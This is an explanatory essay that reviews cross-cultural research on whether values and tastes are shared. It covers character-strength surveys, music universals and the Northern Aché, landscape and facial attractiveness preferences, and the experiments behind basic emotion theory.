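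Surveys of character seem to provide the missing evidence. The psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman developed a questionnaire about 24 "character strengths", including curiosity and love of learning. In *Character strengths in fifty-four nations and the fifty US states* (2006), Nansook Park, Peterson and Seligman analysed the answers of 117,676 adults who completed it online. Americans scored highest on kindness, fairness, honesty, gratitude and judgment, and the order was similar in most other countries. In *Character strengths in 75 nations* (2015), Robert McGrath analysed the answers of more than a million people and again found broad agreement. The top five on average in his study were honesty, fairness, kindness, judgment and curiosity. Love of learning was not in the top five in either study.

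The questionnaire behind these rankings asks people what they are like, so the rankings don't directly show shared priorities. Someone who agrees that they find the world interesting has not said that curiosity matters more than modesty. The participants had also gone to a website to learn about their own character, so they were probably more curious than their neighbours. One of the love-of-learning statements is about going out of one's way to attend educational events, which has little relevance for a herder who lives far from any.

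In *From the Equator to the North Pole* (2006), Robert Biswas-Diener asked 123 Maasai in Kenya, 71 Inughuit in northern Greenland and a group of American students more directly whether each of the 24 strengths existed, whether it was desirable, and whether they would want their children to have it. Agreement was high in all three groups. This is evidence that people outside the industrialized world endorse these strengths, but as with Pew's question about religion, nobody had to choose between the items. A Maasai parent might want a curious child and still care much more that the child was obedient, so surveys that make parents choose are better evidence of their priorities.

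The Christian bishop Augustine, among other thinkers, condemned curiosity. In his *Confessions*, written around the year 400, he called it a disease and a lust of the eyes. He thought it drew people to stare at mangled corpses and to investigate the workings of nature only for the sake of knowing, when the knowledge was of no use to them. The monkey experiments isolated almost exactly this desire to know for its own sake. Augustine admitted that he felt curiosity too, and that a dog chasing a hare or a lizard catching flies could distract him from serious thoughts.

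Augustine objected to seeking knowledge for its own sake rather than for the sake of God, but he did not object to learning itself. In the Confessions, he observed that free curiosity had taught him his first language better than fear had taught him Greek. He and a modern scientist could therefore agree that knowledge is good but disagree about whether to spend a lifetime studying animals for the sake of knowledge alone.

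Other societies have valued knowledge highly but restricted who may have it. Among the Baktaman of New Guinea, whom the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth described in 1975, men passed through seven grades of initiation over many years. Each grade revealed new secrets, and sometimes that what the men had learned earlier was false. Women were never supposed to learn any of it. The *Gautama Dharmasutra*, an ancient Indian law book, restricted knowledge by rank. If a Shudra, a member of the lowest of the four classes, deliberately listened to the sacred Vedas, his ears were to be filled with molten metal or resin.

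The threat of such a punishment is evidence that some Shudras wanted to listen, and so that curiosity crosses ranks. It is also evidence that the people who wrote the law thought the Vedas were worth knowing, though they gave no weight to a Shudra's wish to know them.

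## Music in recordings, listening tests and a society without dance

Researchers can record a song and play it to people on another continent, which they cannot do with a marriage or an initiation. They can therefore ask separately whether music is alike everywhere and whether people like music from other cultures. They have learned much more about the first.

### What recordings and ethnographies have in common

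*Statistical universals reveal the structures and functions of human music* (2015), by Patrick Savage and colleagues, analysed 304 recordings from an encyclopedia of world music. No feature they tested was present in every recording, but 18 were common in all nine regions they compared. These included a steady beat, words, and singing in the chest voice (the register of ordinary speech). They also found ten features that tended to occur together, such as percussion, dance and group performance.

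They were counting recordings rather than societies, and a people may have a steady beat in its dances but not in its laments. Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, add that the recordings were not a systematic sample of the world's music, and that coders often disagreed about their features. They assembled a better sample in two parts, one of written descriptions of singing and one of recorded songs.

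For the written part, they searched the whole Human Relations Area Files archive and found music in 309 of 315 societies. Other documents showed that the remaining six, including the Hazara and the Tajik, have music too. They then collected 4,709 descriptions of singing from the 60 societies that Curry and his colleagues used to study moral rules, and all 60 had songs with words.

To find out what people sing for, the researchers compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents, so that an ethnographer's general interest in ritual would not be mistaken for a link between ritual and music. They tested 20 proposed links, first using the archive's topic labels and then a keyword search. Both methods supported 14 of them, including links with dance, healing, mourning, infant care and greeting visitors. Only the keyword search linked song with love, perhaps because the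 nearest topic label was for arranging marriages.

The evidence from coded ethnography that music is a shared practice is about as strong as such evidence gets, but this doesn't mean that everyone endorses music. The Taliban banned most music in Afghanistan in the 1990s and again after 2021, while permitting unaccompanied religious chants. The bans also applied to the country's Hazaras and Tajiks.

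### Guessing what a foreign song is for

For the recorded part of their sample, Mehr and colleagues looked for a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song and a love song from each of 30 regions. They found 118 of the 120, from 86 societies. Almost 30,000 visitors to a website then heard songs drawn at random and guessed which of the four kinds each was. Listeners were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They did best with dance songs (54%), followed by lullabies (46%) and healing songs (43%). People who had never heard traditional music did about as well as everyone else.

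Listeners could barely identify love songs (26%), although Western pop music is full of them. Mehr and colleagues suggest this is because love songs come in many styles.

Bertolo, Snarskis and colleagues (2025), in *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, enlarged the collection to 1,007 ten-second excerpts in 413 languages and added six uses of song, such as work, mourning and children's play. The sound of a song again helped to predict its use, and this held for the new uses too. Related cultures also had somewhat similar songs, so common ancestry explains part of the resemblance between distant peoples.

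The guessing experiment shows that a stranger can often tell what a song is for by listening to it. This is close to Berlin's idea that people can understand values they don't hold. A listener may recognize that a song would soothe a baby or get a crowd dancing without wanting to hear it again.

### Variation within and between societies

Mehr and colleagues also asked how much singing differs between societies. They reduced the written descriptions to three dimensions: how formal the occasion was, how lively, and how religious. On each dimension, the variation within a typical society was about six times the variation between societies. For example, the Kanuri of West Africa had the least formal singing on average, but a song of average formality across all the societies would not have been unusual among them.

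This ratio describes the occasions on which people sing, not how similar the world's music sounds. It may be too high even for those occasions, because errors and gaps in the descriptions also add to the variation within each society. The three dimensions captured only about a quarter of the variation in the descriptions.

Passmore, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories*, studied the sound of 5,242 songs from 719 societies. Trained listeners had coded the songs for features such as tempo, nasality and ornamentation. Differences within societies accounted for 54–72% of the variation, and differences between societies in the same language family or region for 29–43%, so the variation within societies was at most about two and a half times the variation between them. In human genes, the comparable figures are 93–95%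 within populations and 3–5% between them, although Passmore and colleagues caution that the calculations for music and genes differ slightly.

Together, the two studies suggest that peoples sing on a similar range of occasions but in recognizably different styles. *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity* found that the best predictor of how unusual a song sounded was which society had performed it. Someone who moved to a distant country would probably find music for dancing, worship and grief there, but it might not sound like any music they had chosen to listen to before.

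Passmore and colleagues also tested whether musical styles follow the history of peoples. They matched songs from 121 societies with data on the societies' languages and genes. Societies within about 4,000 kilometres of each other tended to have similar music, but once the researchers controlled for distance, the links with language and genes were weak. There were regional exceptions. In Africa, differences in language explained up to a third of the variation in one aspect of style, though that comparison included only 20 societies.

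The weak match between music and genes suggests that ancestry does not fix musical taste, and that peoples can take up new styles or drop old ones without changing their language or mixing much with their neighbours.

### The rhythms people expect

Studies of recordings depend on what trained listeners notice, and most of those listeners learned Western music first. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, avoided this problem by asking people to copy rhythms. People make small mistakes when they copy a rhythm, and these mistakes shift the rhythm towards the ones they expect.

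A participant taps along to a repeating two-second cycle of three clicks with random gaps between them. The computer then plays the taps back as the next rhythm to copy. After five rounds, as in a game of telephone, the rhythm reflects mostly the participant's expectations and little of the original. For example, gaps of 0.45, 0.58 and 0.97 seconds might drift towards 0.5, 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1:1:2.

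The team tested 39 groups in 15 countries, from students in cities to villagers in Bolivia, Mali and Botswana. In every group, the tapping clustered around rhythms in which the gaps between taps form ratios of small whole numbers. The test allowed for other results, whereas the love scales had the three components of love built in. A group could have tapped the random rhythms back nearly unchanged, or drifted towards complicated ratios, but none did.

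The groups differed in which simple ratios they were most drawn to, often in ways that matched the local music. Wherever they lived, students and people tested online tended to resemble Americans. A study that relied on them would have missed much of the variety, and online surveys of other tastes may miss variety too.

Jacoby and colleagues suggest that simple ratios keep music stable as people copy it from one another, much as an alphabet keeps spelling stable when handwriting varies. This would explain why very different traditions have a common structure. But the participants tapped rhythms rather than choosing what to listen to, and people can accurately reproduce a rhythm they find dull.

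### A preference the Tsimane' did not have

Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or *consonant*, and others unpleasant, or *dissonant*. Many scientists assumed that this preference was innate. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose traditional music has no harmony. The researchers played sounds over headphones to 64 people in a village that outsiders could reach only by canoe, and to 50 other Bolivians and 48 Americans, and asked how pleasant each sound was.

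Americans clearly preferred consonant chords, and Bolivians from a town and from the capital preferred them less strongly. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Like the other groups, they preferred laughter to gasps, which shows they understood the task, and they disliked *roughness*, the harsh fluttering produced by two tones very close in pitch.

In a second study, McDermott and colleagues layered recordings of Tsimane' songs to make harmonies. Forty-seven American musicians preferred the consonant versions, although the songs were foreign to them. Fifty Tsimane' listeners had no such preference, though they consistently liked some songs better than others. They could usually tell when one tone was out of tune with the others, but even those who did best at this did not prefer consonance.

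*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* later reported the same difference between hearing and liking. The Tsimane' resemble Americans in which pairs of notes they tend to hear as a single sound, but they still did not prefer the consonant pairs.

Other researchers have questioned how far these findings apply elsewhere. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* points out that a preference can vary with exposure to Western culture and still have a partly biological basis. That is fair, since biology may make it easy to learn to like consonance, but it does not support the claim that people like consonance without learning to.

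A later study of the Tsimane' provides better evidence that people learn to prefer consonance. In *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025) asked 107 villagers 16 questions about matters such as schooling, trade, phones and church hymns. Only the half with more contact with the outside world preferred consonance, and only slightly. The preference was stronger among townspeople, stronger again in a large Bolivian city, and strongest in Boston. The groups did not differ in the other preferences measured. The researchers did not think a survey could reliably measure exposure to Western music, so they can't say how much of the difference came from hearing it.

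The Tsimane' results concern what people like, so they are more direct evidence about what people value than the rhythm test is. They also show that people's tastes can differ without conflicting. A Tsimane' listener who is indifferent to harmony would hardly mind if all harmonies were consonant, while an American would mind a good deal if they were all dissonant.

Musical tastes do conflict between some traditions. Singers of *sutartinės*, a kind of Lithuanian folk song, deliberately sing notes so close in pitch that they sound rough together. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* reports that these singers rated a rough interval more favourably than other people did, although their automatic reactions to it were no different. They seem to have learned to value a sound that people tend to dislike automatically, and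 music that suited everyone else would not provide it.

### A people who do not dance

Singh, who worked with Mehr on the song collection, thought that dance and lullabies were universal until the anthropologist Kim Hill told him about the Northern Aché. In *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025), Singh and Hill draw on more than 120 months Hill spent living with the group between 1977 and 2020. As far as they know, no anthropologist has ever seen the Northern Aché dance or sing to a baby. Because Hill observed the group for so long, this is much stronger evidence of absence than when an ethnographer simply doesn't mention a behavior, as is usually the case.

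The Northern Aché do have music. According to UC Davis, adults sing alone, except when they sing the church songs that missionaries introduced. Men sing mostly about hunting, and women mostly about loved ones who have died. Parents calm their babies with playful talk, funny faces and giggling. So on present evidence, music itself remains an absolute universal.

Singh and Hill think that population collapses probably ended both practices, and that the Aché also lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire in those collapses. Such losses are more likely in a small population, because a skill can disappear with the few people who know it well. Even in the last decade before peaceful contact in the 1970s, there were only about 560 Northern Aché, in 18 to 20 bands, according to *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*.

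Some independent evidence fits this account. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* reports that the Aché are genetically closer to farming peoples who speak related languages than to the region's other foragers. Aché myths also describe ancestors who took refuge in the forest. *This Indigenous Group Doesn’t Sing to Babies or Dance* (Tarita, 2025) reports that the Southern Aché still dance and make music in groups. But they have had more contact with outsiders, so they may have learned some of this from their neighbours.

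It is less certain when the Northern Aché lost dance and lullabies. Singh and Hill accept that the loss may instead have happened when the group settled on reservations, where its puberty ceremonies and hunting magic also disappeared. In either case, dance and lullabies had to be taught, and something interrupted the teaching.

### The comparison with fire

Singh and Hill compare dance and lullabies to making fire, which people have to invent and pass on, rather than to smiling, which babies do without being taught. Fire-making is Brown's own example of a near-universal. *Use it or lose it*, a study of how Neanderthals got their fire, names five peoples in a sample of 93 hunter-gatherer groups who could not make it when ethnographers described them. One of the five, the Northern Aché, remembered only parts of the method. The Sirionó of Bolivia said they had once known how. If all their fires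 went out, they raided a nearby settlement to get fire.

Singh says the findings do not rule out evolved adaptations for dancing and responding to lullabies, but that cultural transmission matters much more than he had suspected. Researchers could test whether the capacity remains by playing lullabies to Northern Aché babies or by watching how readily adults learn to dance. If missionaries have introduced dancing since 2020, a quick and enthusiastic response would support Singh's view.

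The comparison works less well for what people value. The Sirionó still wanted fire, since they were willing to fight for it. Singh thinks Aché parents would presumably find lullabies useful, but he infers this from how lullabies affect babies elsewhere and does not report that the parents missed them. People may be able to live without dancing for generations and not miss it.

The Aché case has also contributed to a debate about why music evolved. One theory is that music bonds groups, and another is that it advertises how strong an alliance is. Before Singh and Hill published their study, Patel and von Rueden (2021) objected that both theories are incomplete because people in many small societies rarely make music together. An abstract from the Cultural Evolution Society (2024) conference partly answers this objection. It reports that collective music was rare in the societies it covers,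 but that each had some or had once had it.

Such societies seem unusual. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* found more than one voice in 67% of the songs in a large world collection, and only 4% of the well-sampled societies had no group singing. But collectors may have favoured public performances over someone singing quietly at home, which would make solo traditions look rarer than they are.

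### Whether another people's music would do

The Mbendjele BaYaka of the Republic of the Congo sing while they work. Chittar, Jang and colleagues (2023) followed five women as they searched for wild tubers for *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts*. The women were more likely to sing in large groups, especially among people they knew less well, and when they were carrying a baby. At ceremonies, the BaYaka combine many voices and rhythms. A BaYaka woman who joined a Northern Aché camp would still hear songs, but she would lose most of the ways she uses music.

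Few experiments have asked whether people enjoy the music of strangers. In one of the best, Hauke Egermann and colleagues (2015) played the same 19 pieces to 40 Canadians and 40 Mebenzélé, foragers from the Congo rainforest who had not heard Western music. Western pieces that excited or calmed the Canadians had similar effects on the Mebenzélé. But the two groups did not agree about which music felt positive or negative, and the researchers found no similarity between the groups' responses to Mebenzélé music.

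How easily one kind of music can replace another therefore depends on what people want it for. A foreign song can rouse or soothe. Constance Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) found that American babies relaxed more to lullabies in unfamiliar languages than to other foreign songs. Adults can also come to like new music, as the Tsimane' seem to be doing, and recorded styles such as hip-hop have devoted listeners on every continent. But a Northern Aché woman who sings about her dead sister could not replace her song with another people's lament, however moving she found it.

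*One size (doesn’t) fit all* describes a meeting of Baniwa women in the north-west Amazon whose mothers and grandmothers had sung them many lullabies. With their own babies, the women had found it easier to play the radio or a song on the phone. At the meeting, they decided that they had lost something, and partly blamed the change for their children's slower development and for the children speaking Portuguese instead of Baniwa. They planned to use their phones to record the lullabies of older relatives upriver, then learn the songs and sing them to their children.

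## Preference tests of landscapes, faces and art

People learn much of their taste in music from the music around them. An inborn sense of beauty is more likely to show in how they respond to landscapes, because our ancestors had to choose where to live long before anyone painted landscapes, and a bad choice could be fatal.

### The savanna hypothesis

In 1980 the American ecologist Gordon Orians proposed the *savanna hypothesis*, that people everywhere are drawn to open grassland with scattered trees. The reasoning, as set out in *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind*, is that early humans on the African savanna could see predators coming, move easily and hide among the shrubs and trees, so those who liked such places were more likely to survive.

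John Balling and John Falk (1982) tested whether people have an inborn preference for savanna. They showed slides of savanna, desert, rainforest, deciduous forest and coniferous forest to Americans in six age groups, from eight-year-olds to people of 70 or over, and asked how much they would like to live in each place and how much they would like to visit it. Primary-school children preferred savanna to the other four. From mid-adolescence on, people liked the more familiar environments just as much. Balling and Falk had expected an inborn preference to be clearest in children, who have had less time to grow attached to other landscapes, but they claimed only limited support for the hypothesis.

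Falk and Balling (2010), in *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference*, ran a similar test in the rainforest belt of Nigeria. Two of their three groups were secondary-school pupils from rainforest and mangrove areas, most of whom had never known any other landscape. The participants overwhelmingly chose savanna as the best place to live. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, since familiarity should have favoured the forest. But savanna also looks more like farmland than rainforest does in photographs, and the pupils may have wanted to live where it is easy to build and grow food.

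Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, cite a similar study by Han, whose participants liked tundra and coniferous forest best. For their own test, they used computer-generated images instead of photographs. They made nine versions of one landscape, combining three levels of vegetation with three of hilliness, and showed them in pairs to 140 people. The participants were two groups of Swedish students and members of five indigenous peoples: the Jahai of Malaysia, the Lokono of Suriname, the Makalero and Makasae of East Timor, and the Wayuu of Colombia. For each pair, participants chose where they would rather live. Linguists adapted the question to each language. The Makasae, for example, chose where they would build a house.

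The Swedes liked the middle picture best, with moderate hills and moderate vegetation. All five indigenous groups preferred the densest vegetation, the opposite of what the savanna hypothesis predicts. The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, and 15 of the 17 Jahai were men. Still, a preference that evolution had given to everyone should not have disappeared in all five.

Familiarity explains part of the result. More than half of the Jahai, Lokono and Makasae participants preferred the picture that most resembled where they grew up. Only 15% of the Wayuu did. Most Wayuu herd goats in largely semi-desert country, so they may have chosen dense vegetation because they lacked it. Hägerhäll and colleagues suggest that people who live off the land think about how they could use it, while students look for something new, or pick the middle option because they are used to taking tests.

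A 2019 study by Kimberly Meidenbauer and colleagues also casts doubt on an inborn taste for nature. According to UChicago News, the children in the study liked nature less than adults did, and older children's preferences were closer to their parents'.

The *prospect-refuge theory* of the British geographer Jay Appleton is easier to reconcile with these results. It holds that people like places where they can see without being seen. According to *Pleistocene Hypothesis*, Appleton thought that people have inborn desires for opportunity and safety, and that taste in art is an acquired preference for particular ways of satisfying them. But the theory can explain a liking for either open ground, which offers a view, or dense trees, which offer a hiding place. If the theory is right, what people share in their taste for landscapes is as abstract as what they share about marriage.

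### The "most wanted" paintings

In the 1990s Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two Russian-born artists in New York, commissioned opinion polls in more than ten countries about what people liked to see in a painting. They then painted each country's "most wanted" picture. Most were bluish landscapes with water, trees, people and animals. Even the Kenyan one looked more like New York State than Kenya.

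Some writers took these poll results as evidence for an inborn taste in landscape. The philosopher Arthur Danto objected that printed calendars had already spread such scenes around the world, and most Kenyans had a calendar at home. Defenders of an inborn taste reply that calendar makers chose these scenes because people everywhere already liked them. That could be true, but the polls can't confirm it, because the calendars reached people first.

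The polls also asked about each feature separately. A person may like blue, lakes and historical figures and still dislike a picture that combines them, so the "most wanted" painting may not have appealed to anyone.

### Dividing taste into shared and private parts

Polls show what is popular but not how closely individuals agree. To measure agreement, researchers have many people rate the same images twice, then divide taste into a *shared* part, people's tendency to like the same images, and a *private* part, each person's stable departures from the common ranking. The second rating lets researchers separate private taste from noise, such as when someone gives a painting 7 one day and 4 a week later.

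Suppose half of a large group rates four images as Ana does, the other half rates them as Ben does, and each person repeats their own ratings a week later.

| Image | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Quarry | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red painting | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Blue painting | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The averages for the lake and the quarry, 6 and 2, each lie 2 points from their midpoint of 4, which gives a shared part of 2 squared, or 4. Ana's and Ben's ratings lie 1 point from each image's average, which gives a private part of 1 squared, or 1. Private taste therefore makes up 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the total. For the paintings the two distances are reversed, so the private share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Everyone prefers the lake to the quarry, but Ben's half of the group prefers the painting that Ana's half dislikes.

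Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, introduced this approach for faces. In three experiments with varied faces and raters, he found that private taste affected ratings about as much as shared taste. Other researchers had misread high values of Cronbach's alpha as evidence that people largely share their standards of facial beauty. This statistic rises with the number of raters, even if any two of them agree only weakly.

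In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 95 women in Vienna, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who rated by their own taste, private taste made up 74% of the total for the artworks (1.34, against 0.46 for shared taste) and 36% for the faces (0.68, against 1.18). Cronbach's alpha for the artworks was 0.92, close to its maximum of 1, although the ratings of any two women correlated at only about 0.2 on average.

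Individual tastes in faces seem to come mostly from personal experience. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a 2015 study in which even identical twins disagreed about who was attractive.

### More agreement on natural things than on made ones

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared how much people agreed in their ratings of faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors and interiors, and artworks. They measured agreement by how closely each person's ratings followed the average of everyone else's, with 1 as a perfect match. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* reports scores of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. People were about equally consistent with themselves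 in every category, so careless answers do not explain the low scores for buildings and art.

In another task, reported in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen longer. They again agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes. Key presses are slightly better evidence of priority than ratings because they take more effort. Weinberger, Christensen and colleagues (2021) also found that people's responses varied less for natural landscapes than for built settings.

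Vessel suggests that people agree more about faces and landscapes because judgments about them are more likely to affect everyday decisions, which leads different people to value similar features. This is plausible, but measured agreement also depends on which images the researchers chose. Hönekopp pointed out that private taste seems to play a larger role when the images are similar. A varied set of faces could therefore produce more agreement than a set of similar paintings, even if people's tastes were equally shared in both.

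Agreement within one population may also come from shared surroundings. The Swedish students agreed fairly well with each other about landscapes, and so did the five indigenous groups, but the students preferred different landscapes from the indigenous groups.

### Faces across cultures

Agreement about faces extends much further. In *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2026) asked people in seven countries on five continents to rate 195 Czech faces. People from different countries agreed substantially on who was attractive, although people from the same country agreed more. If global media caused this agreement, heavy social media users should have agreed more than light users, but they did not. But all the participants were online, so even the light users had probably seen many foreign faces.

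Familiarity affects how much people agree about which faces are attractive. In *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences*, Coetzee, Greeff and colleagues (2014) found that white Scottish and black South African students agreed more about Scottish faces than about African ones, presumably because both groups knew European faces well. People can also agree for different reasons. In *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness*, Japanese and American ratings were correlated, but the features associated with attractiveness differed between the two groups.

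In *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness*, Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues studied 1,550 faces from ten countries, each rated by people of the opposite sex from the same culture. In every country, faces were rated less attractive the further their shape was from the local average. Men also preferred more feminine faces in women, but women did not prefer more masculine faces in men. The preference for locally average faces fits Brown's idea that people base their standard of beauty on the faces they see.

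Symmetry had no effect in that study, and *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. But in 2007 Anthony Little, Coren Apicella and Frank Marlowe found that both British people and the Hadza foragers of Tanzania preferred symmetrical faces. The results probably differ because Little and his colleagues altered photographs to make the faces more symmetrical. Kleisner and colleagues point out that an asymmetrical face is almost always an unusual one, so the Hadza may have been avoiding unusual faces rather than asymmetry itself. In a related study, the Hadza preferred average Hadza faces but not average European ones.

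### Symmetry and curves in simple shapes

People also agree about some simple abstract shapes. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected about 400,000 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. People everywhere liked squares better than other rectangles and showed no sign of preferring the golden ratio, the proportion of about 1.6 to 1 that many writers have considered ideal. National preferences correlated at 0.84 for rectangles and 0.77 for curved lines, compared with 0.25 for two-note melodies. However, Japanese participants liked straight lines, which the French liked least.

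These figures compare countries' averages, so they can be high even if individuals disagree. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) cites research that found large and stable differences between people in which rectangles they liked. It also describes an experiment in which four-year-olds noticed symmetrical patterns as readily as adults but did not prefer them, so the adults' preference may be learned.

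Lee and colleagues tested no one from small-scale societies. Gerardo Gómez-Puerto and colleagues partly filled this gap with a study of curves, which found that people in communities in Mexico and Ghana, as well as in Spain, preferred curved outlines to angular ones. Colour preferences may be less universal. Chamberlain reports that a theory linking people's favourite colours to the objects they like works well for Americans but fails for the Himba of Namibia.

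### A closer test of the pattern

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten sets of ratings from about 20,000 people to find out how individuals differ, as well as how much. People mostly valued the same features in faces but weighted them differently. With artworks, some people's preferences were the reverse of the majority's. In one collection, most of the 553 raters preferred figurative to abstract art, but 28% leaned towards abstract art.

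Two of Higashi's other results count against the distinction between natural and made things, although this one seems to support it. In a set of photographs, most people preferred landscapes and architecture, while 29% leaned towards still lifes and close-ups, so preferences did not divide between natural and built subjects.

The other result comes from *XPASS-Vis* (2026), in which 129 students in Japan and China rated artworks, fashion and landscapes. The artworks came from the same collection as before, but far fewer of the students went against the majority. The average rating of an image also predicted an individual's rating about equally well for art and for landscapes, with a correlation of 0.48 for each. The landscapes came from videos of people walking in 101 countries and may well have included streets and buildings, so this is not a clean comparison of nature and art. Still, it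 suggests that agreement depends on the viewers and the images, and that the gap in agreement between nature and art is not fixed.

### Beauty that someone has to design

People who design buildings, parks or paintings usually start from their own taste. If agreement is as low as Vessel and colleagues found, a designer's favourite building would please other people only a little more than one chosen at random. Much of the disagreement is between people of similar age and education in the same city, so choosing a designer from one's own culture would not help much.

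People seem to predict others' taste less well for abstract art than for faces. Leder and colleagues asked half of their participants to rate images as other people would. Their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who gave their own opinions of faces, but at only 0.64 for abstract art. Training in art may not make people agree much more about abstract works. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) had 50 art history students and 50 psychology students describe abstract works on 14 scales. The students agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales, which included whether they liked it, and knowing more about art made little difference to how much they agreed.

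This matters more when people have to share the result. Ana and Ben can hang different paintings at home, but they have to live with the same skyline and the same planned landscapes. Planners' tastes may also be unusual. In the study by Hägerhäll and colleagues, Swedish landscape architecture students had the strongest preference for half-open landscapes.

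## Recognition experiments and the dispute over basic emotions

If joy, grief and affection are alike everywhere, people share much of what makes a life go well or badly, even when they disagree about art or marriage. Researchers can't observe feelings directly, so most of the evidence comes from asking people what emotions they see in photographs of faces.

### The case for basic emotions

*Basic emotion theory* holds that humans evolved a small set of distinct emotions, usually listed as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, each with its own facial expression that people everywhere make and understand. The theory's best-known defender, the American psychologist Paul Ekman, at first believed that people learn from their culture what expressions mean. He wrote in *An argument for basic emotions* (1992) that his own results forced him to give up this view.

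Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen (1969), in *Pan-cultural elements in facial displays of emotion*, showed photographs of faces to people in the United States, Brazil and Japan, and in two societies without writing, the Fore of Papua New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo. For each face, participants chose one of six labels. The table, based on the results reproduced in Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, shows whether the most common answer in four of the groups was the expected one, and gives the answer only where it was not.

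| Expected answer | United States | Japan | Fore, in their own language | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Fear | 88% | 71% | 54% | 40% |
| Disgust or contempt | 82% | 82% | 44% | Sadness, 26% |
| Anger | 69% | 63% | 50% | 64% |
| Surprise | 91% | 87% | Fear, 45% | 36% |
| Sadness | 73% | 74% | Anger, 56% | 52% |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Every group recognized the smile, but the Fore and the Sadong did much worse than the others on most of the remaining faces.

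In 1971 Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested Fore who had seen little of the outside world, and replaced the labels with short stories, such as one about a man whose child has died. They asked adults to pick the matching face from three photographs. Between 69% and 100% chose correctly for happiness, anger, sadness and disgust, depending on the other two faces. Fear was harder to identify, and when the other faces showed surprise and sadness, only 28% chose the fearful face, slightly worse than guessing. Children scored higher than adults, but they had only two faces to choose from.

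Ekman (1972) wrote in *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, a report to the US military agency that had funded him, that the research had "conclusively settled a controversial issue". The results show that isolated people match faces to emotions far better than chance, but they are much less conclusive about whether there are six separate emotions, because the Fore often confused fear with surprise.

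### How the question affects the answer

Both studies used *forced choice*, in which participants must pick from a short list of labels or faces. This raises agreement because people can work by elimination. Someone who is sure which face is happy has fewer options left for the other faces.

The list can also steer people to a particular answer. The psychologist James Russell gave people different lists for a face meant to show anger. Most called it contempt with one list, disgust with another and frustration with a third. When the list included both anger and frustration, only about one person in eight chose anger.

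Ekman (1993) points out that Carroll Izard found agreement on most emotions even when people described the faces in their own words. But Izard's participants came from literate cultures that had contact with one another. When E. Richard Sorenson, Ekman's co-author, asked isolated peoples to label faces freely, he did not find the expected pattern.

*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) compared 54 Himba, who herd cattle and goats in remote parts of Namibia, with 68 visitors to a Boston museum. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Half sorted freely, while the other half repeatedly heard a list of emotion words in their own language.

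When the Himba sorted the faces freely, they put smiling faces together and wide-eyed, "fearful" faces together, but mixed up the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They mostly described the piles by what the people were doing, such as laughing or looking at something, while Americans mostly named feelings. Even the Americans mixed sad faces with disgusted ones until they heard the emotion words, and then they sorted the faces into six clear groups. Hearing the words changed the Himba's sorting less.

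The experiment shows that forced choice made recognition look easier and more uniform than it is, but not that the Himba lack anger or sadness. They were looking at Americans posing American expressions, and "laughing" may be the natural description of a laughing face.

Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, found a more striking disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. They asked 36 adolescents to point to the face of someone who felt a particular emotion. All chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. For anger, only 6% chose the scowl, while more than half chose the gasping face, with wide eyes and an open mouth, which Westerners usually see as frightened.

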